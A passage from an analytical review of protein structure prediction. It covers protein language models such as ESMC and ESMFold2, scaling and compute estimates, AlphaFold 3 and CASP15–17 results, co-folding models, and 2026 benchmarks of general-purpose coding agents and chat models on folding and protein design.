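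ESMC's training run would take about 19 years on a single H100 GPU running at 40% of its maximum speed. If skipping the search saves computing equivalent to one minute of GPU time per protein, the total saved would match the computing used for training after about 10 million proteins. A laboratory interested in a few hundred proteins would never reach that number, but it benefits once somebody else has trained the model. Biohub (2026) far exceeded that number, using ESMFold2 to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures.

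Running the language model adds little computation to each prediction. At two operations per parameter per residue, one pass of the 6-billion-parameter ESMC over a 256-residue protein takes about 3 trillion operations, roughly a tenth as many as one pass through AlphaFold 2's much smaller network.

Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, reports a roughly tenfold speedup from leaving out alignments. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 takes 15.8 seconds for 1,024 residues on an H100, only 1.3 times faster than AlphaFold 3. This comparison probably excludes AlphaFold 3's database search. If so, most of the speedup comes from skipping the search and little from a faster network.

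The same difference in training compute appears across the field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much as top specialised models such as AlphaFold. It had compute estimates for 163 biology models, 66 of them language models of proteins or nucleotides. It compared only the models that were among the four largest of their type when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones.

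Epoch AI also estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 3.7 a year for the top language models since about May 2021, and by 2.2 a year for the top specialised models since about May 2022. Both grew faster before those dates. The difference between the two rates is uncertain, because counting the ten largest models instead of the four largest changes the estimates to 2.7 for language models and 4.3 for specialised ones, with very wide margins of error.

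The tenfold difference in training compute between language models and AlphaFold 2 is a poor measure of their relative efficiency. AlphaFold 2 receives an alignment for each protein and learns only to predict structures. A language model must learn evolutionary information from raw sequences, and biologists also use it for other purposes, such as predicting the effects of mutations.

### Whether the gains level off

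ESMC did not plateau as ESM-2 had. EvolutionaryScale found that its contact accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute up to 6 billion parameters, as smaller experiments had predicted. Neurohive reports an R² of 0.99 for the fit. EvolutionaryScale describes the returns to scale as "non diminishing", but this is true only on a logarithmic axis. The largest model used 19 times as much compute as the smallest. If the trend continued, achieving the same gain again would take 19 times the compute of the largest model, or about 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

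Yoo attributes ESM-2's plateau to its smaller dataset, plausibly, since a larger network can't learn about protein families that are missing from its data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the ESMC models also differ from ESM-2 in design and training schedule. The benefit of more computing extends beyond contacts to finished structures, since Yoo's slides also show ESMFold2's accuracy rising with the computing used for ESMC, both for single chains and for pairs of proteins.

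Other recent studies found less regular trends. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) trained models on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. They found no sign that more data had stopped helping, but some years' additions made the models worse. They measured predictions of protein function, so their result may not carry over to structure. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that ESM models represent viral proteins less well than cellular ones. Larger models also helped some viral families much more than others, so a smooth average can hide groups of proteins that benefit little from scale.

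The return on computing also depends on what the model predicts. Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, replaced the alphabet of amino acids with 4,096 learned codes that also carry information about a residue's surroundings. They trained models to predict the next symbol and fitted the loss to a power law,

Loss ∝ C^(−α),

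where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.020 for amino acids and 0.038 for the codes. A tenfold increase in computing would thus cut the loss by about 4.5% with amino acids and 8.4% with the codes. The two losses measure different tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, and the codes came from the 150-million-parameter ESM-2, whose training the fit does not count. Pourmirzaei and colleagues chose that small version because an earlier benchmark had found only marginal gains from larger ones relative to their running cost.

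### Stored coevolution or rules of folding

Biohub hypothesises that a language model trained on sequences from all of life will learn the rules of how proteins fold and interact. Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 instead stores statistics about pairs of short sequence motifs that tend to touch, and looks them up when given a new protein. Sergey Ovchinnikov, whose group had earlier used metagenomic sequences to model protein families with unsolved structures, co-authored the study.

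Their first clue came from isoforms, variants of a protein that a cell makes by joining the pieces of a gene's message differently. They collected 18 isoforms missing part of a compact domain. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices that normally cover the water-repelling core, and without them the rest would probably not keep its shape. Yet ESMFold predicted nearly the same structure for the rest as it has in the complete protein, to within 0.81 ångströms, and left the core exposed. It made similar errors on many of the other isoforms.

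This counts against the idea that ESMFold has learned the physics of folding. But AlphaFold 2 made the same mistake, with an error of 0.49 ångströms on the myoglobin variant, so the problem is not specific to language models. Nobody has determined the structures of these isoforms. The archives of folded proteins used to train such networks also contain few examples of chains that fail to fold.

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They hid everything except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed the residues on the outer side of each. For segments 50 to 100 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered the contacts in half the pairs once 22 residues were visible on each side. Revealing the same number of residues at random places was only about 40% as effective. This suggests that ESM-2 doesn't have to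 recognise the whole family before predicting a contact, because scattered residues would then have helped about as much as neighbouring ones.

The contacts often returned suddenly. In SusD, a starch-binding protein from a gut bacterium, ESM-2 went from predicting no contact between two helices to predicting the complete contact when the extra residues visible on each side increased from 13 to 14. Among segments 50 to 100 positions apart that regained their contacts, 76% had more than half of the recovery occur when a single residue was added. This looks like recognition of a stored pattern, but it doesn't fully exclude recognition of whole folds, because a long enough continuous stretch may identify the protein.

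A rough calculation by Zhang and colleagues shows how much room such storage would need. They assume 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 residues and 400 numbers for each pair of positions. Storing every pair would take

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 400 ≈ 261 billion parameters.

If each residue has only about four important partners, the total falls to about 4 billion, near the size at which ESM-2 stopped improving much. The match is suggestive, but the assumptions are so rough that the estimate could be off several-fold. ESMC's continued improvement at 6 billion parameters doesn't refute the idea, since its data cover many more families and it would therefore have more to store.

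Thorstenson's results also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on familiarity with similar proteins. Contact accuracy was 30 to 36 percentage points lower on 29 newer proteins without close relatives in the sequence database than on a standard set. Part of that gap may exist because the newer proteins were harder.

*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) describes a more artificial test, which swaps the letters of the amino-acid alphabet consistently, for instance by turning every leucine into an aspartate. The swap leaves the correlations between positions unchanged, so a Potts model fitted to the relabelled alignment gives exactly the same contacts. ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts on average over nine proteins. Model size made little difference, with 4.2% kept at 8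 million parameters and 3.5% at 3 billion. MSA Transformer, a language model that takes an alignment as input, kept 15%.

Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a language model has learned coevolution. They have shown that these models don't compute contacts from correlations alone, as a Potts model does. But a model that stored motif statistics would also fail their test, because its motifs would be recorded in the ordinary amino-acid alphabet. A model that had mastered the physics of folding would fail too, because a chain with charged aspartates in place of its water-repelling leucines would probably not fold, and the model would correctly change its prediction.

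ESM-2 kept 66% of its predicted contacts when amino acids were replaced only with chemically similar ones. In cytochrome c, these replacements changed 76 of 104 residues and preserved 70% of the contacts, whereas random changes at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. ESM-2 had therefore learned something more general than particular sequences, at least for some proteins. In protein G, another small protein, replacements with similar amino acids preserved only 7% of the contacts. Larger versions of ESM-2 tolerated such replacements better, so scale did make the model somewhat more general.

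Biohub's best evidence for general rules comes from laboratory tests. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins to bind five targets important in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36% to 88% of the small designed proteins bound, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so ESMFold2 was not simply retrieving known binders. It could still have combined familiar motifs in new ways, and the folding network had also learned from known structures.

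The researchers also found a feature in ESMC that responds to the "nucleophilic elbow", a sharp turn that positions a reactive atom in many enzymes. Neurohive reports that the feature was active in 75 of 99 enzymes with this turn, which between them had 25 different overall folds. Evolution produced the turn independently in many families, so separate statistics for each family could not explain a shared feature, but the motifs shared between families that Zhang and colleagues propose could.

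The evidence fits the idea that these models learn reusable local patterns better than the idea that they memorise whole protein families or learn physics. Such patterns can carry over to new proteins, which is consistent with SimpleFold's good results on artificially designed ones. If this is right, a larger model should help most when its training data also contain new patterns, and least on proteins built from motifs that are rare in those data. Steinegger's main question about ESMFold2 is how well it predicts the structures of proteins very different from known ones.

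## AlphaFold 3 and later models of protein complexes

By 2022, predictions of single protein chains were so accurate that CASP could measure little further progress. Many researchers turned to complexes, in which a protein binds other proteins, DNA, RNA or small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts all these kinds of complexes with one network. Researchers call such networks co-folding models. Complexes are still much harder to predict than single chains. Most of the leading groups in recent CASP rounds have used AlphaFold as a base and gained their advantage from better sequence alignments, more candidate structures and better selection among them. Larger training runs probably help too, but researchers can't use the published comparisons to separate their effect from that of changes in design and data.

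### From single chains to complexes

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on single chains. Within days of its release in 2021, as couteiral recalls, users found they could make it predict the structure of a pair of proteins by joining the two sequences with a flexible linker or a large gap. The model could use coevolution between chains as well as within them. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* describes the results of this method as successful but not consistently accurate. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version that DeepMind trained on complexes, did better, though not as well as AlphaFold 2 on single chains.

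A model of a complex can have every chain right and still attach them at the wrong place, so assessors need a score for the interface. The usual one is DockQ, which Sankar Basu and Björn Wallner introduced in 2016:

DockQ = (1/3) [ F_nat + 1 / (1 + (iRMS/1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (LRMS/8.5)²) ].

F_nat is the share of the true contacts between the two chains that the model reproduces. iRMS is the RMSD, in ångströms, of the backbone atoms near the interface. LRMS is the RMSD of the smaller chain after aligning the larger one to its true position. If a model has 60% of the contacts, an iRMS of 3 and an LRMS of 8.5, its DockQ is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.43. By convention, a model is acceptable if its DockQ is at least 0.23, medium quality from 0.49 and high quality from 0.80.

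### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 was built around amino acids. Its structure module moved backbone frames and rotated side chains, which drug molecules don't have. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a network that uses more general units called tokens. A token is a whole amino acid or nucleotide, or a single atom of a small molecule.

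The alignment has a much smaller role in AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 revised it through all 48 Evoformer blocks, while AlphaFold 3 processes it in four simpler blocks and then discards it. Any information extracted from the alignment must by then be in the pair representation, which now describes pairs of tokens. The main part of the network, the Pairformer, has 48 blocks. They refine the pair representation with much the same triangle operations as AlphaFold 2, and also update a single list of numbers for each token.

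A diffusion module then produces the coordinates of every atom. Like SimpleFold's flow matching, it turns random noise into a structure in steps. During training, it learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from slightly noisy coordinates and how whole molecules fit together from very noisy ones. DeepMind had noticed that removing most of AlphaFold 2's complicated structure module reduced its accuracy only slightly, which encouraged the team to drop the frames and the built-in treatment of rotation.

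Diffusion produces a different structure from each starting noise, and every structure has sharp local detail, even where the prediction is uncertain. Early versions of AlphaFold 3 produced false compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues largely fixed this by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, where such stretches appear as long, loose loops.

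AlphaFold 3 learned to predict the structure within individual chains much faster than the interfaces between them. Accuracy within chains reached 97% of its maximum in the first 20,000 training steps, but accuracy at protein–protein interfaces took 60,000 steps to reach the same level. Accuracy on some tasks peaked and began to decline while accuracy on others was still improving, probably because the network was memorising the few examples it had of the declining tasks. The team changed how often each kind of data appeared in training and stopped training when overall performance across the tasks was best.

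### CASP15: AlphaFold without DeepMind

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but its software dominated the results. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, note that 37 of the 41 complexes in CASP15 (90%) had at least one successful model, compared with 31% in CASP14. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* attributes the increase directly to AlphaFold.

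The organisers' baseline, an unmodified copy of AlphaFold-Multimer, came only 31st, with a summed Z-score of 12.3 against the winner's 35.4, according to *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server*. Wallner's laboratory did particularly well by running AlphaFold under varied settings to generate very large numbers of candidate structures.

No group stood out on single chains. In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) found that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some form, and that many of them took special care to build deep alignments. AlQuraishi said in The Decoder's *CASP15* that the field had already made its easy gains.

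### CASP16: alignments, sampling and selection

DeepMind did not compete in 2024 either, but it opened a web server for AlphaFold 3 just as CASP16 began. Entries from the MULTICOM team took four of the top five places for the 40 complexes in the main part of the contest. Daisuke Kihara's laboratory came first when the assessors added two extra challenges. Nearly all the leaders relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, and even they predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

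Progress from CASP15 to CASP16 was modest. On complexes without antibodies, the best group's average DockQ rose from 0.55 to 0.59. The average for ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, also rose, from 0.43 to 0.47, so the best group led it by 0.12 in both rounds. Some of ColabFold's rise may have come from newer parameters and databases, and some from easier targets. When the assessors matched targets from the two rounds by difficulty, the best model from any group averaged 0.67 in CASP15 and 0.72 in CASP16, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). A second method of matching gave somewhat stronger evidence of improvement.

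About half of the groups built better alignments than the standard ones, and these groups did better on average. To isolate the effect, the organisers asked everyone for an additional model made from the same ColabFold alignment. Only 11 groups took part, and most did worse with the shared alignment than with their own. But some had also put less work into the additional model. PEZYFoldings, which had generated 1,000 to 2,000 candidates per target in the previous round, made only five for this test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the alignments alone contributed.

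In another experiment, the organisers supplied a large pool of candidate structures, typically 8,040 per target, so that groups without much computing power could compete. Only three groups improved their average DockQ by more than 0.05. The leading groups had already generated thousands of their own candidates, often with the newer AlphaFold 3. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is becoming "a competition of scale" rather than a contest of methods.

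Generating a good candidate is of little use if the program can't recognise it. By pure chance, a group's first choice would be the best of its five models 20% of the time. The AlphaFold 3 server managed 25%, and most of the top groups less than 40%. PEZYFoldings reached 58%. It passed each AlphaFold 2 structure through a retrained copy of the network and combined the two estimates of confidence:

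final confidence = (1 − s) × original + s × refined,

where s is the lDDT agreement between the structures before and after. The new estimate thus counts most where the retrained network has left the structure alone.

Modelling only part of a protein sometimes worked better than modelling all of it. One target was a complex of LRRK2, a very large human protein, with a regulatory protein called 14-3-3. Jianyi Yang's laboratory modelled only the 154 residues of LRRK2 around the interface and reached a DockQ score above 0.75. When it used the full-length protein, the laboratory scored about 0.4, no better than anyone else.

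### Antibodies in CASP16

An antibody and its target, called an antigen, have no long shared history that could leave correlated mutations, because the immune system assembles and mutates antibodies within one animal's lifetime. CASP16 had eight antibody-antigen complexes, and ColabFold failed on all of them.

The winning group, kozakovvajda, produced acceptable models for five targets. It used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of the separate proteins, then used a conventional docking program to try billions of ways of fitting them together. It refined the best fits with molecular dynamics and AlphaFold-Multimer, and used AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence scores to choose among them.

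Zhang and colleagues checked whether AlphaFold 3 could have done as well with more attempts. They ran it with 1,000 random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices, and got 5,000 models per target. The models it ranked first averaged a DockQ of about 0.27, against 0.47 for the best group in the contest. The assessors also looked for any model of at least medium quality in each pool of candidates:

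| Candidates per target | Antibody targets with a model of medium quality or better |
|---|---|
| About 8,000 from the organisers' pool | 2 of 8 |
| 5,000 from AlphaFold 3 | 5 of 8 |
| About 370 submitted by all groups | 6 of 8 |

AlphaFold 3 produced a good model for five of the eight targets but ranked a good model first for only two. The small pool of submitted models did best, probably because they came from many different methods, although the groups had already selected them from much larger searches. For one complex, no pool contained even an acceptable model. With only eight targets, the ranking of methods could easily change in another round.

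### CASP17

The 2026 round ended with a conference in Rome in November. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 186 participating groups and nearly 26,000 submissions. It also lists 31 protein targets that the organisers released without saying how many copies of each chain they contained. CASP16 had introduced this kind of test as an extra.

In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories: single chains, complexes overall, immune complexes, predicting the number of copies and estimating the accuracy of models. The team's system, EnsembleFold, collects additional evolutionary data, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their candidates. The team adapted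 it to one of China's Tianhe supercomputers.

This method is close to the one that won CASP16, but it uses several engines instead of one or two. The Xinhua report gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so readers can't tell from it whether predictions improved on those of 2024, or how much the supercomputer contributed.

### The case for larger training runs

All that sampling happens after training, but some developers think the larger gains will now come from training itself. In NetEase's interview *对话顾全全* (2026), Quanquan Gu, who led work on the co-folding model SeedFold at ByteDance, says the field is rich in data but short of computing power. SeedFold trained on 26.5 million structures, about twice as many as AlphaFold 3, while about 1.3 billion are publicly available. The PDB holds only about 240,000 experimental structures, so roughly 99% of SeedFold's training structures must have been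 predictions by other networks.

Gu says that SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 across the FoldBench benchmark with the same 25 candidates per input, whereas some rivals had needed 128 or 256 to claim a win. Gu has since founded a company on the idea that scaling works for structure prediction. In November 2026 the company released its first model, NovaAtom-Lite, which beats both AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic's unpublished successor to it, IsoDDE, on parts of FoldBench.

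Qiao, Ding and colleagues at the company Iambic Therapeutics ran a more controlled test in *NeuralPLexer3* (2024). They trained one co-folding design at several sizes and counted the operations each size required. Accuracy between molecules kept rising up to the largest version, which has 700 million parameters, even though accuracy within molecules had stopped rising at a smaller size. This fits the training curves of AlphaFold 3, where interfaces took longest to learn.

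The largest version of NeuralPLexer3 predicted 52.7% of protein–protein interfaces acceptably, compared with 52.3% for the older AlphaFold-Multimer. The test's margin of error was about six points either way. Scaling up improved NeuralPLexer3, but only to the level of an earlier design. Qiao and colleagues enlarged the model and the data together, so the result doesn't show which of the two improved the interface predictions.

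### OpenDDE's scaling plot

The developers of OpenDDE, an open co-folding model released in July 2026, make the broadest claim, that success on antibody complexes rises with training scale, but by less and less as the models grow. Their paper, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026), plots this relationship for six models: AlphaFold 3, SeedFold, ESMFold2, OpenDDE and two versions of Protenix, ByteDance's reproduction of AlphaFold 3. The first Protenix and AlphaFold 3 are low on the curve, and Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE are high. IsoDDE appears only as a reference level slightly above OpenDDE, because Isomorphic has not disclosed how it trained the model.

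Hua and colleagues measure scale by a simple proxy:

training tokens = steps × number of GPUs × tokens per example,

training cost = training tokens × parameters.

For OpenDDE, this gives 2.04 × 10^10 tokens and, with 655 million parameters, a compute estimate of about 1.33 × 10^19. The calculation uses 400 GPUs for every stage, but the last stage ran on 64. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 1.16 × 10^19, a small difference on such a plot.

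The proxy, tokens multiplied by parameters, is far lower than the number of operations needed to train a co-folding model. For language models, the number of operations is roughly proportional to this product, with a factor of about six, because each parameter acts about once on each token. In a co-folding model, many parameters act on every pair of tokens, so in an example with 384 tokens, such a parameter acts 384 times for each token. The triangle operations then combine each pair with each possible third token, and the diffusion module trains on dozens of noisy copies of every example.

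The hardware gives a better estimate. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours, enough for at most about 5 × 10^23 operations. Even at a tenth of the chips' top speed, the run would have used nearly 4,000 times the proxy estimate.

The proxy's underestimate of computing matters because it is larger for some models than for others. OpenDDE stores 384 numbers for each pair of tokens, while AlphaFold 3 stores 128. OpenDDE's developers estimate that this tripled the Pairformer's parameters and multiplied its computation by nine. The proxy reflects only the tripling, so the plot probably overstates the benefit of extra computing. ESMFold2's position is also doubtful, because the proxy counts only trainable parameters and so omits the large language model that its developers had already trained.

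The models also differ in more than scale. OpenDDE splits each residue into smaller units, such as backbone and side chain, and computes how these units relate before it places any atoms. Its loss function rewards surfaces that fit together. In the final stage of training, 13% of its examples came from a database of antibody structures, up from none at the start. Because the plot measures accuracy on antibodies, this change alone could have raised OpenDDE's position on it.

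Closely related models can score very differently. On 164 complexes released too recently for the earlier models to have trained on them, the top-ranked prediction was acceptable for 66.4% of interfaces with OpenDDE, 50.0% with Protenix-v1 and 21.9% with OpenFold3, another reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Because such similar models differ this much, six points from five projects are weak evidence for a scaling law. Hua and colleagues accept that architecture, data and training strategy probably explain some of the scatter.

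### More candidates and the problem of choosing

More computing at prediction time has a clearer but narrower benefit. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's top-ranked predictions of antibody complexes kept improving as they used more seeds, up to 1,000, while predictions of other kinds of complex generally improved little. Drawing more diffusion samples from the same seed made no significant difference, which suggests that the network determines where the antibody binds before the diffusion module runs.

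If each seed has a probability p of producing a good model, the chance that at least one of n independent seeds does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each seed has a 1% chance of producing a good prediction, a hundred seeds give a 63% chance of at least one. Adding candidates can't make the best one worse, so the accuracy of the best candidate rises with the number of seeds for almost any model whose outputs vary. A user benefits only if the program can also identify that candidate.

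Hua and colleagues tested how OpenDDE's antibody predictions changed with the number of seeds. On FoldBench, the share of targets with at least one successful model rose from about 66% with one seed to over 90% with hundreds. The share whose top-ranked model was of high quality rose only from about 28% to 34%. On the newer complexes, the first share rose from about 67% to nearly 90%, and the second from about 35% to 38%.

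These curves exaggerate the contrast, because the first-choice curve counts only models with a DockQ above 0.8. A fairer comparison applies the same threshold, 0.23, to both:

| Antibody test set | OpenDDE's first choice | Best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| PXMeter-AB | 51.0% | 65.9% |
| FoldBench-AB | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| 2026ARK-AB | 66.4% | 80.1% |

Always selecting the best of the sampled predictions would add 12 to 15 points without more training or sampling. Rosetta mostly had the opposite problem, since its energy function usually favoured the true structure but its search rarely found it.

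### Is coevolution the limit?

In an essay, couteiral argues that AlphaFold and its successors learned mostly to extract coevolution, and that this source of information is nearly exhausted. In couteiral's view, neither sampling nor scale addresses this main obstacle. Coevolution is strongest within one protein, somewhat weaker between proteins that have long bound each other, much weaker between proteins and DNA, and absent between a protein and a drug, because a drug has no evolutionary relatives.

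One of the essay's examples is an experiment on CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP in a pocket. Researchers changed every residue of the pocket to glycine on the computer, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the same position. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanines, the models still placed ATP there. The resulting overlap between atoms shows that this second prediction is wrong, even without an experimental structure for comparison.

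In CASP16, too, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on the diversity of sequences in the alignment, especially for interfaces between two different proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* lists new interfaces without coevolution or templates among the hardest cases. AlphaFold 3 also loses accuracy on single chains with shallow alignments, much as AlphaFold-Multimer does, although it processes the alignment much less.

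Abramson and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They wrote that the lack of evolutionary information between molecules was not a substantial obstacle, and pointed to their improved results on antibodies. couteiral agrees that antibodies are the clearest case where coevolution doesn't help. In the essay, couteiral argues that most of an antibody's structure hardly varies, so a designer has only a few loops to arrange, and AlphaFold has learned enough about favourable shapes for such a small search. This explanation works better for antibody design than for prediction, where the network must also find the right place on the antigen.

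Later results on antibodies favour Abramson and colleagues. On the 164 recent complexes, three models from 2024 and 2025 succeeded on 17% to 25% of interfaces. OpenDDE succeeded on 66%, although it had no more coevolution between antibody and antigen to draw on. Whatever its cause, this improvement shows that the absence of coevolution did not put a fixed limit on the success rate.

couteiral's case is stronger for drugs. NeuralPLexer3 placed 80% of small molecules correctly on a standard benchmark, but only 61% when the molecule or its pocket was unlike those in the training data. Hua and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy on protein interfaces and accuracy on drugs, so the gains on antibodies may not carry over.

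In the essay, couteiral also rejects data and computing as the root cause, because companies with billions of dollars could buy more of either. The costs do look small, since OpenDDE's training would have cost about $660,000 at the hourly price couteiral used in an estimate for AlphaFold 2. But companies that can afford larger runs haven't necessarily tried them, and Gu complains that they mostly haven't. couteiral notes that IsoDDE roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, but this can't settle the question because outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from Isomorphic's private data.

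couteiral's remedies are to build more physics into the models and to collect data of a kind the PDB largely lacks, such as many similar molecules bound to the same protein. A project called OpenBind, at Britain's national synchrotron, aims to determine a couple of thousand new protein–drug structures a week at full scale, each with a measurement of how tightly the drug binds.

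## General-purpose language models that predict protein structures

In late 2026, researchers began testing whether general-purpose chat and coding models could predict protein structures without calling a program such as AlphaFold. Training these models takes far more compute than training AlphaFold 2 did, but they aren't designed around protein geometry. So far they do well mainly when they can look up the structures of related proteins, and they are far less accurate than specialised networks on unfamiliar proteins. Their successes are also hard to explain, because their training data may include protein sequences, papers about prediction methods and the structures they are asked to predict.

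### Dream-Folding-Bench

In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on targets from CASP16. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run its own programs. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom from a sequence. The agents could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold or ESMFold. They could search sequence and structure databases in the open-book setting but not in the closed-book setting.

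Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 open-book and 24.1 closed-book. A random model scores about 20, so even the best agent averaged only slightly better than chance without databases.

The agents' open-book scores depended heavily on whether the database contained a close template. When it did, they came near AlphaFold 3. When a template search found no match, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. If AlphaFold 3 averaged 80 on those targets, for example, the agents averaged less than 40, as the best CASP groups did on free modelling targets from 2006 to 2014.

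CASP16 took place in 2024, so the agents' training data could have included some of the published structures. This probably helped very little, because an agent that had memorised the coordinates of many targets would have scored well above the closed-book score of 24.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at pairs of attempts that the same agent made at a protein in one session. Feedback from Rosetta or a traditional force field identified the better attempt barely more often than chance. One likely reason is that Rosetta's energy is most informative close to the true structure, and two poor models may both be far from it. An agent with more time could make more attempts, but it would have no good way to choose among them. AlphaFold 3 and OpenDDE have a milder form of this problem with antibodies.

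The abstract's conclusion is that "we have totally underestimated the power of coding agents" on protein folding. That seems fair for template-based modelling, where an agent can now do in one session what took the field years to develop. It is much less convincing for targets without templates.

### The conditions of early CASP rounds

Another recent benchmark tests frontier models under the same conditions as competitors in early CASP rounds. Jonathan Ouyang's December 2026 post *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* reports that the models beat the best automated methods of the time.

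Those methods are a weak baseline, since predictions without a template were essentially random in the first round. Unlike any program of the 1990s, the models have learned from thirty years of papers on structure prediction. If the benchmark uses the original targets, their structures have also been public for decades. The result therefore can't show how well a general-purpose model would have done with only the knowledge available at the time.

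A few months earlier, Ouyang had separately tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins the way a human expert could. Ouyang used stronger controls, checked the model's written reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that frontier models rely on recall.

Monitoring the reasoning is useful but can miss recall. Recall is easy to spot when a model writes down a protein's name and then describes the known structure, but a model may also use memorised information that does not appear in its reasoning. The check is therefore more likely to underestimate recall than to exaggerate it, which makes Ouyang's conclusion more credible for the model tested. Closed-book results for Fable 5.2, a newer model, are consistent with the same explanation, since its accuracy nearly disappeared on recent targets it could not look up.

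### OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases

In November 2026 OpenAI published a preprint, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*, and a summary, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The researchers tested GPT-6 models on 14 kinds of protein task. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

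The models did better on two related tasks that do not require folding a protein from its sequence. GPT-6.2 docked small molecules successfully in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialised network. It also scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. Docking is an obvious candidate, because researchers usually build docking tests from published structures.

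Most of the release concerns designing new proteins for given purposes. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. However, specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). According to the same article, the specialised design network RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper. OpenAI replies that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding.

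In a computer test of designing proteins around a required piece of structure, 43.7% of an internal OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

Good results in protein design don't imply good structure prediction. A designer can choose a regular shape that is easy to reason about, and a project can succeed even if most of the designs fail. In structure prediction, the sequence is given and usually only one fold is right.

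Anthropic's design results provide even less evidence about whether a language model can fold proteins. In August 2026 the company reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that Claude had designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of individual designs binding. Claude did this by running specialised design and folding programs. Horsman (2026) notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Anthropic's prompt included about 30,000 tokens of advice on how to run such a project. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) attributes the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, which scored the designs and which the prompt had told Claude to use.

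Anthropic also allowed the search considerable compute, up to $10,000 per target, or roughly 2,500 hours on an H100 GPU, according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). The same post describes how an internal model then rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised programs in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. General-purpose models can thus make structure prediction cheaper even if they can't do it well themselves. Ouyang mentions a further Anthropic release that appeared to show the language model itself predicting structures.

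### What Claude has learned from protein sequences

A language model could learn about proteins from sequence databases or from what people have written about them. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, separated these two sources by using proteins that almost nobody writes about. The test set contains 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function. None of the families has a solved structure or more than three papers about it.

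Tu gave each model the beginning of a protein and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first. Tu then repeated the test on a shuffled copy of the same protein. Shuffling keeps the amino acids but destroys their order, so a model that relied only on how common each amino acid is would do equally well on both. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

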